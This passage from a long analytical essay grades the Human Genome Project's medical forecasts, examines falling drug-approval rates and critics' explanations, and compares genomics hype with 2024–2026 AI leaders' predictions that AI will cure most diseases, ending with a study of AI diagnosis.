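| Designer drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | not met | New diabetes drugs came mainly from research on hormones and the kidneys |
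| Designer drugs for Alzheimer's disease | 2020 | late | The first drug clearly shown to slow it, modestly, won full approval in 2023 |
| Treatment of mental illness transformed | 2020 | not met | Doctors still relied mostly on the kinds of drugs they had in 2000 |
| Complete transformation of therapeutic medicine | 2015 to 2020 | not met | Most patients get much the same kinds of treatment as before |
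| Six times as many drugs as in 2000 | 2020 | not met | American regulators approved about 650 new drugs in 20 years, not 2,500 |
| Average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | not yet due | American life expectancy is about 79 |

Eight of the 24 graded forecasts came true by their deadline, and only one of those eight was about treatment. The count means little because the forecasts overlap and some were easy, but forecasts did worse the further their subject was from DNA sequencing. Forecasts about tools came true early. Tests for common diseases were available on time but predicted poorly. Treatments for single-gene diseases came late and in small numbers, and the big promises about common diseases mostly failed.

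Drell and Adamson predicted far too few genomes and far too many cures on the same page. Progress in gene therapy has since sped up. Norman, in *Clinical development success rates for durable cell and gene therapies*, counts 30 long-lasting cell and gene therapies that the FDA has approved since 2017, up from none. Several treat cancer, so the number of inherited diseases they treat is smaller.

The grade for cancer is the most debatable. Jesse Salk, an oncologist and co-founder of a sequencing company, told GEN that Collins had been more right than he probably realized. Oncologists now look for patterns of DNA damage across a whole tumor as well as for single faulty genes. For example, if a tumor has a very large number of mutations, that is a reason to try drugs that free the immune system to attack it. Salk admitted that doctors have too few treatments to match what they find.

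GEN judged the forecasts "fairly accurate overall," which is generous. Two of the people it consulted had a commercial interest in the topics they were asked about: a gene therapy executive on gene therapy, and a seller of anti-aging supplements on aging.

### How many drugs reach the market

Critics of genomics most often cite the share of drugs entering human trials that regulators eventually approve. The drug developer liangchang points out in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* that this share fell during the era of genomics, from about 10 percent in 2014 to nearer 8 percent by 2020.

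A drug has to pass three phases of trials and then a regulator's review. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives the chance of passing each stage for 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying the four gives the overall rate:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7 percent.

The lowest figure is for Phase II, when companies usually find out whether a drug works in patients.

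For earlier decades, *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications. The industry figures for 2006 to 2015 and 2011 to 2020 come from the trade group BIO.

| Period | Approved, out of every 100 drugs entering trials | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | about 10 | Filipova and colleagues |
| 1980s | about 20 | Filipova and colleagues |
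| 1990s | about 12 | Filipova and colleagues |
| 2006 to 2015 | 9.6 | BIO |
| 2011 to 2020 | 7.9 | BIO |
| 2014 to 2023 | 6.7 | Chancellor |

The figure for the 1980s is uncertain because the early studies were surveys that often covered fewer than 100 drugs. If it is roughly right, most of the decline came before any company could have used the human sequence. There has been no sign of a recovery since. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry in 2025 were unchanged from 2024.

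In 2000, Collins and colleagues wrote that most drug companies expected genomics to supply the majority of their future drugs. The approval rate is good evidence that no change on that scale has made drug development more reliable. It reveals little about whether genes are a good guide to drug targets, because so few companies have used them to choose targets. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8 percent of the programs in active trials.

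Suppose 1,000 programs enter trials and 7 percent of those without genetic support succeed. If none had support, they would produce 70 drugs. If 48 had support and succeeded 2.6 times as often, those 48 would produce just under 9 drugs and the other 952 just under 67, about 75 in all. The approval rate would rise from 7 percent to 7.5 percent.

A change in which diseases companies work on could easily hide a gain that small. Chancellor notes that a growing share of programs are for cancer, where only 4.7 percent succeed. If 5 percent of cancer drugs and 9 percent of other drugs succeed, moving one program in eight from other diseases to cancer lowers the average success rate by half a percentage point, even though neither kind of drug has become less likely to succeed. Genomics may have encouraged the move by giving cancer researchers many new targets.

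Chancellor also says that companies now give up on weak drugs sooner. The share of drugs passing Phase I fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to under 40 percent in 2021–2023. But this explains less than it seems to, because giving up early on a drug that would have failed anyway saves money without changing the overall success rate.

Genetics looks better in the detailed figures than in the average. For 2006 to 2015, BIO found higher success rates at every phase for rare-disease drugs and for trials that used a biological marker, often a genetic one, to choose patients. Drugs for widespread chronic diseases did worse than average.

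liangchang offers another reason why genetics has not raised the rate, which is that researchers picked the best targets first. PCSK9 was an exceptionally clear signal, and the ones that remain are fainter. That sounds plausible, but Minikel and colleagues found no significant difference in usefulness between older and newer findings. They also estimated that companies had tested only 1.1 percent of the genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease in people. Many of the rest involve proteins that drugs can't easily reach.

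### Was the premise wrong?

Michael Joyner, a researcher at the Mayo Clinic, and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth think the forecasts failed because genes have too little influence on common diseases. Joyner and Paneth (2019) examined the figure in Collins's 1999 lecture that maps the routes from a disease gene to better medicine, and argued that almost every route had failed or stayed narrow.

Their strongest argument concerns prediction. Simple measurements, some needing only a tape measure and a scale, often predict as well as hundreds of genetic variants or better. They also sharply criticize the story of John, the smoker who quits when he learns that a gene has raised his risk of lung cancer sixfold. Smoking raises the risk at least 20-fold, so he already had a much stronger reason to quit. Nobody had found a gene with a sixfold effect on lung cancer, and an analysis of 18 studies did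 not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks.

Berkowitz (2020), in *Sequencing the Human Genome Was Supposed to Revolutionize Treatment of Disease*, gives an evolutionary reason for the weak effects. People with a severe genetic disease tend to have fewer healthy children, so variants that cause such diseases on their own stay rare. The planners of the association studies knew this argument but thought it did not apply to common diseases. As Wade explains, they reasoned that natural selection cannot remove a variant that does its harm after people have had their children, so such variants could become common. They were right that many of the variants are common, but almost none of these has a large effect.

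Joyner and Paneth are less convincing on treatment. A variant with a weak effect can still lead to a strong drug, as had already happened with the diabetes genes. Later drugs weakened two of their judgments. In January 2019 they described the new cystic fibrosis drugs as having modest effects, but Trikafta reached the market that October. They said that association studies had not filled the drug pipeline, which is still generally true, but Casgevy came from one. They also wrote that trials of using genes to set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, had shown no benefit, although a 2017 trial in about 1,600 patients having hip or knee surgery had found a modest one.

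Their broadest test is the health of the whole population, where they find no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or anything else. That is a fair test of Clinton's promise to revolutionize the treatment of most diseases, but even a superb treatment for a rare disease would fail it. If doctors cured all 100,000 Americans with sickle cell disease and each lived 25 years longer, average US life expectancy would rise by about three days.

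In *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed* (Noble, Noble and Bourret, 2026), the physiologist Denis Noble and his co-authors argue that biologists made a deeper mistake by thinking that genes control living things, when cells actually use genes as tools. Their main evidence that cells control their DNA is that cells correct errors in copying it. In 2012, researchers at Johns Hopkins University got DNA to copy itself by chemistry alone, with about one error in every 4,000 bases. At that rate, one copy of the human genome would contain 750,000 errors. Living cells make fewer than one error in 10 billion bases because they find and correct mistakes.

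Few biologists would dispute these facts about DNA repair, which they have studied for decades. But cells make their repair enzymes from genes, and the accuracy of DNA copying has no obvious bearing on why so many variants contribute to diabetes or why drugs fail. Noble and his co-authors also say that scientists had promised cures for all the major diseases by 2010, but Collins's dated forecasts were for tests by 2010 and drugs by 2020.

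A better argument comes from Noble's own field. Several proteins together keep the heart's pacemaker cells in rhythm, and if a drug blocks one of them, the others make up for much of the loss. If most diseases work this way, drugs aimed at a single protein will often disappoint, which may partly explain why so many drugs fail in Phase II. Genetics is still useful, though. If a variant in a gene changes people's risk of a disease, their bodies have not fully made up for its effect, which may be why drugs aimed at such genes succeed more often.

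### Too early, or held up?

The project's defenders say that the direction was right and the timescale wrong. Collins invoked his First Law of Technology to make this argument. Eric Green, his successor at NHGRI, told GEN that the genome project had met goals many people thought unreachable, which taught its leaders that bold goals speed up science. He values predictions as inspiration and as a way to measure progress. That is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but everyone else should discount forecasts that scientists make partly to inspire people.

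Two senior geneticists, Leon Rosenberg and Huntington Willard, made the best case for patience in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 2010. They wrote that vaccines, antibiotics and organ transplants had usually taken 25 years or more to get from discovery to patients, and that the genome would be no different. Most working scientists seem to have agreed. Butler's *Human genome at ten* reported a *Nature* poll of more than 1,000 life scientists, most of whom expected the revolution in medicine to be decades away. But they answered after ten disappointing years, so the poll doesn't show that they had expected such a long wait in 2000.

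The record since 2010 fits this view quite well. Gene therapy, which looked like a failure in 2010, was only late. But the defenders have no date by which they would admit to being wrong. Buchanan complained that scientists can never be held to account if they always place the benefits in some distant future. Weiss added that the project should be compared with what else the money could have done, since most disease comes from causes other than genetic variation. Nobody has made that comparison properly, and it would be very hard to do.

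Other people blame the time it takes to get from the laboratory to the clinic. According to BIO (2021), an average drug takes 10.5 years to go from its first human trial to approval. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that trials in 2025 typically needed more than 16 months to recruit their patients, and that development as a whole was taking longer. But slow trials cannot account for most of the wait, because about 13 of the 21 years that Minikel and colleagues cite from genetic finding to approval pass before the first trial.

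Slow trials also don't explain why drugs fail. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77 percent of failures to biology, meaning mostly that the drug did not work or was not safe. Several of these researchers belong to organizations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and they use the figure to argue that animal tests predict human results badly. Groenen, a critic, replied that animal tests were not the root cause. Filipova's team answered in *Six decades of evidence* that Groenen had not shown that poor decisions during development, or economics, were mainly to blame. The 77 percent figure is based on the reasons that companies and researchers reported, and a company that tested a good drug in the wrong patients would also report that it did not work.

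Health systems are a much better explanation for the slow spread of drug-response tests. People break down some drugs at very different speeds because of their genes, and a cheap test can identify many of those at risk. Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told GEN that most patients carry at least one high-risk variant and that doctors can get free guidelines on how to respond. Yet testing in advance was still rare in 2021. Many doctors did not know how to act on the results, and insurers often paid poorly for the tests. In 2023 a European trial of nearly 7,000 patients reported that testing 12 genes before prescribing reduced harmful side effects by about 30 percent, though patients and doctors knew who had been tested, which may have inflated the result.

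Too few people can also explain genetic results. In 2021 the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counselors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. The coalition that Collins had expected to teach genetics to doctors and nurses closed in 2013 for lack of money. *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians* recounts three decades of work on the same problem by researchers in Amsterdam. Mistakes can be serious. Some women have had both breasts removed because of a variant whose effect nobody knew.

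### What would settle it

These explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because each fits a different group of forecasts. The premise was wrong for predicting common disease, and changing regulations will not fix that. Clinics were not ready to use drug-response tests, although the science was mostly ready.

The main disagreement is about drugs for common diseases, and time will help settle it. Drugs that began with the association studies of 2007 to 2012 should reach patients between about 2028 and 2033 if they take the average 21 years. Collins and Green will have been right about the direction if a fair number arrive by the mid-2030s, including some for diabetes or mental illness. If there are still only a few by then, Joyner and Paneth will have been right about treatment as well as prediction.

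A still better test would follow programs from the day a company picks a target for genetic reasons and compare them with others that started in the same year. King and colleagues got a positive result from a similar test for single-gene diseases. The same result for common diseases would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the premise was wrong. Researchers could test the case against health systems by comparing hospitals that have removed the obstacles with similar ones that have not. They could test Noble's view by checking whether researchers who study whole protein networks pick better targets than those who start from genes, which nobody has yet shown.

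### The skeptics who were wrong

When the project began, many biologists thought it would produce very little. According to *Failing to imagine the consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a paper from Washington University in St. Louis, they argued that it cost too much, that the technology might be inadequate, and that nobody would be able to interpret the result. They also argued that much of the sequence would contain no useful information, because much of the genome probably had no function.

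Some of this criticism was reasonable, since researchers lacked the tools to interpret the sequence and still can't say what most variants do. But the critics thought of the sequence as data to be read, when its main use turned out to be as a foundation for other methods. For example, a laboratory can test a pregnant woman's blood by recognizing fragments of chromosome 21, without knowing what the chromosome does.

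The essay gives the project too much credit when it says that without it there would be no association studies, no research on ancient DNA and no CRISPR treatments. Celera was sequencing the genome too, and biochemists developed CRISPR from work on bacteria. Without the public project, all three would probably have come later and perhaps cost more.

The enthusiasts also missed things. GEN pointed out that Collins's forecasts, which run to 2040, don't mention genome editing. Drell and Adamson came closer to allowing for such developments when they wrote that the greatest effects would come from basic knowledge, "usually in unforeseen ways."

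C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, has been on both sides of this dispute. In Scientific American's *The Human Genome and the Making of a Skeptical Biologist*, he recalls an admissions interview in the fall of 2001, a few months after the draft sequence was published. The interviewer, a virologist who had moved into gene therapy, spent the time advising him on how to get ahead. He told Ogbunu to find a way to "cash in on the human genome craze" and added, "This is how we win."

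Ogbunu asked whether the virologist planned to leave gene therapy after what had happened to Jesse Gelsinger. Gelsinger, who was close to Ogbunu in age, had died in September 1999 in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, when his immune system reacted violently to the virus that carried the new gene. The death had already made Ogbunu wary of big ideas in science, and so had his job in Susan Gottesman's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute, on the same campus as the genome project's leaders. Gottesman studied how the bacterium *E. coli* controls its genes, and she hardly mentioned the announcement.

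Twenty years later, he still thinks he was right about a good deal. Many people with a "gene for" a disease never get it, and CRISPR came from patient work on microbes, much like Gottesman's. But he admits that some of his skepticism was "poorly founded and misguided." Sequencing has changed almost every field of biology, he writes, and is now cheap enough for people who study rainbow trout. Gene therapy also recovered. In 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness by delivering a gene in the same kind of virus that the interviewer had been studying in 2001.

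## 2024 to 2026: AI leaders promise cures and biologists recall the genome

Dario Amodei worked as a biologist before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In October 2024, he predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Two years later he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in less than a decade. Many doctors and drug developers called this impossible. A few people who had worked in genomics had already written that they had heard such promises before.

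### What Amodei and Hassabis forecast

Amodei's 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" exists. By this he meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei got his figure by asking what slows biology down. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Scientists knew about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene editor. Amodei guessed that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, but he doubted that it could do so a hundredfold, because experiments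 take time and some depend on the results of others.

CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. Researchers didn't show that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and they didn't find a piece of RNA that the cutting enzyme needs until 2011. The gene-editing tool followed a year later. Researchers therefore spent much of the 25 years on experiments that had to come before the tool, though cleverer people might have done them sooner.

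Amodei also expected AI to cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and improve the treatment of heart disease. He said the human lifespan might double to 150, a number that got a laugh when Clinton used it in June 2000. He conceded that he had no rigorous method and that the details would almost certainly be wrong.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI could help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not" (quoted in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, Huffington, 2026). He also heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind. According to *Cure all disease* (2026), he announced in August 2026 that he would spend more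 time there and wrote that AI should prove its value by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

That month Amodei wrote on X that it would "actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years." According to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), he also admitted that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive and that AI companies had not yet kept their big promises. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he added. In 2010, by contrast, Collins wrote that essentially all of his predictions had come true.

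In September Amodei repeated the forecast but said researchers would have to use AI at every stage of biomedical research, according to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026). On November 10 Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. In it Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, "these will be relics of the past in, I think ..." (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*).

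| Date | Forecast | Condition | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 | powerful AI exists | 2031 to 2036, if powerful AI comes early |
| April 2025 | Hassabis: a cure for all disease, "maybe" | none given | about 2035 |
| August 2026 | Amodei: cures for most human disease are possible | none given | 2031 to 2036 |
| September 2026 | Amodei: the same | AI at every stage of research | 2031 to 2036 |
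| November 2026 | Amodei: four kinds of disease are "relics of the past" | none in that sentence | before November 2036 |

Amodei's deadline has hardly moved in two years, which counts in his favor, but the conditions attached to it have changed more. In January 2026 he still wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off. If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, his 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038, partly beyond the deadline he gave investors. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that his earlier essay had also set a different goal for each of the four diseases. For heart disease he had promised only better treatment.

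The video was part of a share sale for a company whose backers expected it to be worth $2 trillion. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders wrote more cautiously that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach." Even that goes well beyond Collins, who predicted tests within ten years and drugs within twenty, but not the end of any common disease.

### Millennium Pharmaceuticals in 2001

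The most direct comparison with the genome comes from Peter Tummino, a chemist who worked at Millennium Pharmaceuticals in 2001. *Medicinal Chemistry In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Tummino, 2024) opens with the goals that Mark Levin, Millennium's chief executive, set that year for the next five to ten years. The company would lead the world in personalized medicines and in productivity, have five to ten products on the market, and be worth more than $100 billion. Levin was talking about genomics, but his goals sound like those of an AI company in 2024.

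Less than a year after that interview, Millennium laid off 800 people, about a third of its staff. By Tummino's count, the company ended up with one approved drug, Velcade, for blood cancers. Velcade helped many patients, but it did not come from genomics. Chemists at another company made it in the mid-1990s, and Millennium acquired it by buying that company's successor. The Japanese firm Takeda bought Millennium in 2008 for $8.8 billion, less than a tenth of Levin's target.

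Tummino thinks genomics transformed how people develop drugs, and that scientists today would struggle to choose a target without human sequences linked to diseases. But it did not make the industry much more productive. He also points out that genomics increased the need for experienced biologists, who had to work out what each newly discovered gene did in a sick person.

He expects AI to do the same for chemists. By 2024 he was chief scientific officer of Nimbus Therapeutics, which employed one computational chemist for every medicinal chemist and gave both groups an equal say on new compounds. He wrote that AI had so far helped Nimbus more by letting it tackle more kinds of target and make better drug candidates than by speeding up its work. Other companies were promising to be ten times as productive.

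Tummino's employer had committed to mixed teams of people and software, so he had an interest in thinking that they work best. He was also writing about software that predicts how molecules behave and suggests new ones. Amodei describes AI that would interpret results, a biologist's job that a sequencing machine could never have taken over. Tummino's experience at Millennium is therefore better evidence about the AI tools of 2024 than about Amodei's forecast.

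### Jeffrey Reid on incentives

Jeffrey Reid co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, which the drug company Regeneron set up to find drug targets in human DNA. He wrote *Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) for his newsletter, *Tears in Rain*, in response to Isomorphic Labs raising $2.1 billion while promising to "solve all disease." The title echoes Clinton's hope that children would one day know cancer only as a constellation. Reid sees 55 years of such promises from respected institutions, which would take the pattern back to 1971, when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. He writes that none of the promised cures arrived, though most of the efforts produced real and rather mundane progress.

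Reid contrasts this with his own center, which Regeneron announced on January 13, 2014, the day before Illumina launched the machine behind the $1,000 genome. Its stated aim was to "expand the use of human genetics" in defining drug targets and to improve drug development. Reid says people can audit verbs like "define" and "improve." The center had read the protein-coding DNA of a million people by early 2020 and of nearly three million by May 2026. It has given Regeneron more than 40 new targets and treatment programs for conditions including obesity, cancer and chronic liver disease.

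His most prominent success is a drug that treats an inherited form of high cholesterol by blocking the protein made by the gene ANGPTL3. The FDA approved it in 2021. The center deserves only part of the credit, because Kiran Musunuru, later one of KJ Muldoon's doctors, and his colleagues had reported in 2010 that people with broken copies of that gene have very low cholesterol. So twelve years of huge-scale work by people who made modest promises had produced a long list of targets and at most a few approved drugs.

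Reid blames incentives for the grand promises and thinks most people in the field honestly want to help. His point about incentives fits the two companies he compares, since Regeneron could pay for its center out of drug sales while Isomorphic had to persuade outside investors. It also fits Celera and Millennium, which needed stock market investors to believe that genes would soon lead to drugs.

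Incentives are a reason to scrutinize a forecast, but they can't show that it is wrong. Reid's better argument is about the science. Predicting a protein's shape is a problem in chemistry and geometry, but curing a disease also takes physiology, immunology, pharmacology and trial design, so someone who has done the first has not shown that they can do the second.

### The genome as a lesson in ignorance

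Other scientists cite the genome as evidence of how little anyone understands about biology. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, recalled that around 2000 geneticists felt they were "on the downhill slope now of really being able to control biology." More than 25 years later, she said, "I think we realize just how not true that is." Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) contrasts her modesty with the confidence of AI developers, but Doudna was talking about gene editing and did not make that comparison herself.

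Craig Venter told Noema that scientists know less than 1 percent of how the genome's genes function, the same figure he had given twenty years before, and that he had seen little progress since. Rich Law, who replied to Amodei's video on X, claimed that data exists for less than 1 percent of biology. Neither explained how to calculate such a figure, so it is best to take both as ways of saying "very little."

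The science writer Niko McCarty made this argument in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei's essay. McCarty describes how cheap sequencing became and concludes that "our ability to read DNA has outstripped our ability to understand DNA." Biologists still cannot predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. When researchers deleted a seemingly vital gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal.

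McCarty would like AI to succeed and dreams of a computer model that accurately simulates a cell. He argues that such a model has to learn from measurements, so biologists first need faster and cheaper experiments. The genome project's managers faced a much easier version of this problem, because they could tell exactly which data were missing and buy machines to collect them.

In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, questions new claims about the genome rather than recalling an old broken promise. AI companies and universities have trained large models on DNA and say the models can predict the effect of almost any mutation. Salzberg doubts this for two reasons. Heart cells and brain cells have the same DNA but behave very differently, so DNA alone can't explain how genes behave. And with billions of possible mutations,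 nobody will ever run enough experiments to prove the models wrong.

Salzberg overstates both points. Some of these models learn from measurements in many cell types and make a separate prediction for each. Laboratories can also test thousands of mutations at once, and a random sample is enough to show whether a model predicts well. But he is right to ask for independent tests of that kind before anyone believes the claims.

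OpenAI uses the same history to argue for optimism. Its April 2026 document lists the Human Genome Project among advances that made new treatments possible, along with Vesalius's anatomy of 1543 and the cell theory of the 1800s. This is compatible with Tummino's view, because the anatomy and the cell theory also took a long time to help patients. Surgery under anesthetic, for example, began about 300 years after Vesalius published his anatomy.

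### Doctors and drug companies

Most of those who criticized Amodei in 2026 didn't mention the genome. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and prominent supporter of AI in medicine, said "there's no precedent" for new drugs changing everything within five or ten years. He calls himself a Hassabis superfan, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible.

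Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing if Amodei's forecast came true, but considered that unlikely. "The map of biology is still largely a blank page," he wrote in a reply that Marcus (2026) reprints in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Ricks expected "steady and incremental" progress and said the slowest step was proof from randomized trials. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex, called such forecasts "complete BS." He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI firms on a set of 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a viable drug, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*.

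Ricks and Leiden run companies that would lose a lot if AI firms could invent medicines by themselves, though they would also gain by using the same AI. Leiden's test would be strong evidence if Vertex published it. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how old the software was or whether a team of human chemists would have done better with the same compounds.

The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe objects more specifically that the data drug companies already own is a mess. "We don't know how to clean this stuff up and categorize it," he wrote, adding that it might not even be possible. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes him alongside its own account of data kept in notebooks, on floppy disks and on ancient computers. Lowe doesn't mention the genome either, but his objection explains why AlphaFold is a poor guide to the rest of medicine. AlphaFold's developers had the Protein Data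 Bank, a huge and tidy collection of protein structures that biologists had built up over 50 years, and nobody has a similar collection for cancer.

Arianna Huffington argues that habits such as diet and exercise cause most chronic disease, so no drug can cure it. Steve Jones made a similar point about social class in 2000. Their argument is a good reason to doubt cures, but drugs often work in people who don't change their habits. Statins lower cholesterol in people who eat badly, and newer obesity drugs reduce appetite.

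The comparison that spread fastest in November 2026 was with Theranos, a company that claimed to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for defrauding investors. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, made the comparison himself and collected four others. It is a bad comparison because Holmes lied about a machine that already existed, while Amodei was making a forecast, which he has defended in public for two years. The genome project is a closer match because its leaders were mostly sincere and had built something that worked.

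### If discovery took no time at all

The main argument against a ten-year deadline is that AI will speed up the wrong part of the work. Suppose a new drug takes 14 years, with 4 to discover the molecule and 10 to test it in people and get it approved. If AI makes discovery *s* times as fast, the total in years is

4/*s* + 10.

However large *s* becomes, the total never falls below 10. Perfect AI would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast.

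| Assumption | Years before trials | Years of trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative drug without AI | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| AI makes discovery ten times as fast | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| AI cuts discovery to nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| AI also halves the time in trials | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average drug that began with a genetic finding | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| The same, with no wait before trials | 0 | 8 | 8 |

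The last two rows use the averages that Minikel and colleagues cite, and are more favorable to AI. The 4 years start when a company begins looking for a molecule, but the 13 years start when researchers first link a gene to a disease. Researchers spend most of those 13 years working out what the gene does. If AI could do that quickly, the process would be 2.6 times as fast.

Average drug development times make Amodei's deadline look very tight. At BIO's average of 10.5 years from first human trial to approval, a drug that entered trials on the day of his video would reach the market in the spring of 2037, after his deadline for eliminating the diseases. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, made the same point on X and suggested a more modest goal, turning advanced cancer into a condition people live with, like HIV.

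Failed trials would add to the delay. More than nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If a company learns after five years of trials that it picked the wrong target, and its second attempt takes the usual ten years, patients wait 15 years.

The argument is about when new drugs will arrive, not how many. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and companies could test them all, ten times as many new drugs would result. Medicine could therefore make extraordinary progress in the 2040s even if Amodei's forecast for the 2030s was wrong.

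### Amodei's reply

Amodei had anticipated most of this in 2024. He had in mind a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and running experiments, either through robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. He called the idea that AI would only analyze data the most common misconception. Many copies could work on different problems at once, so a slow experiment in one laboratory would not delay the others.

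Semafor described in July 2026 how this might work. Robots would handle mice and slice tissue around the clock, and a scientist could have an AI model design a study, then press a button to start it in an automated laboratory.

Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that develops drugs against aging, told Transformer that robots already do some easy laboratory tasks but are still far from replacing the human hand. McCarty repeats a story from Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film in a dish. This argument depends on how good robots are now, so it could soon be outdated. Kimmel's other point, that his field needs to know how long primates live and no machine can make them age faster, will last longer.

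On trials, Amodei blamed much of the delay on weak drugs. When a drug barely works, researchers need a huge study to tell its effect from chance. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients who do well without and with the new drug. The 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent threshold. Suppose half of patients with some cancer survive for a year on standard treatment. If a new drug raises that to 55 percent, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to show it. If it raises survival to 90 percent, they need about 17.

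He could have cited the leukemia drug imatinib, an example from the history of genomic medicine. Regulators approved it less than three years after the first patient took it. It worked so well that they accepted the return of patients' blood to normal as evidence, without waiting to see how long the patients lived.

Amodei's own example was the Covid vaccines, which he said took nine months and could have taken about two. Those trials needed only months to show who got ill because they ran during a pandemic. In the main trial of Pfizer's vaccine, 170 of about 43,000 volunteers caught Covid within a few months, and 162 of them had received the placebo. Few other trials will have that advantage, especially for diseases like Alzheimer's that develop over decades.

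Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, gave Transformer the critics' main answer. Better drugs would make trials smaller and more likely to succeed, but researchers would still have to wait five years to learn whether patients stay free of cancer that long. Small trials also miss rare side effects. With 17 treated patients, doctors would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000, and they would need about 3,000 patients to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. Most people with a deadly cancer would accept that risk, but a healthy 50-year-old taking a drug to prevent Alzheimer's probably should not.

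Both Amodei and Teslo want researchers to measure something that changes sooner than survival. This worked for the PCSK9 antibodies, which regulators approved in 2015 because they lowered cholesterol, before later trials showed that they also reduced heart attacks. It went badly wrong with torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised the "good" cholesterol doctors associated with healthy hearts. Pfizer stopped a large trial in 2006 because more of the patients taking the drug were dying. AI might find better early signs, but as Transformer points out, it would have to learn them from trials that ran at the normal speed.

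Amodei has asked regulators to prepare for many drugs that "work really well out of the blue." If AI produces drugs as good as imatinib for common diseases, trials will probably be much quicker than the critics expect. But imatinib had a single faulty protein to block, and few common diseases have one. Amodei's timetable depends on AI finding equally good targets in diseases where geneticists have so far found few.

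### AI in medicine by December 2026

AI has come furthest in diagnosis. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The AI and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (2026) gives these results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*:

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
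| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials for the hard cases, so the AI's lead is impressive. But the patients were simulated, and in a real hospital a generalist would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist. Microsoft was also testing its own product. Above all, the study measured correct diagnoses, and patients often need more than a diagnosis. In the British genome pilot, a diagnosis rarely led to a change of medication.

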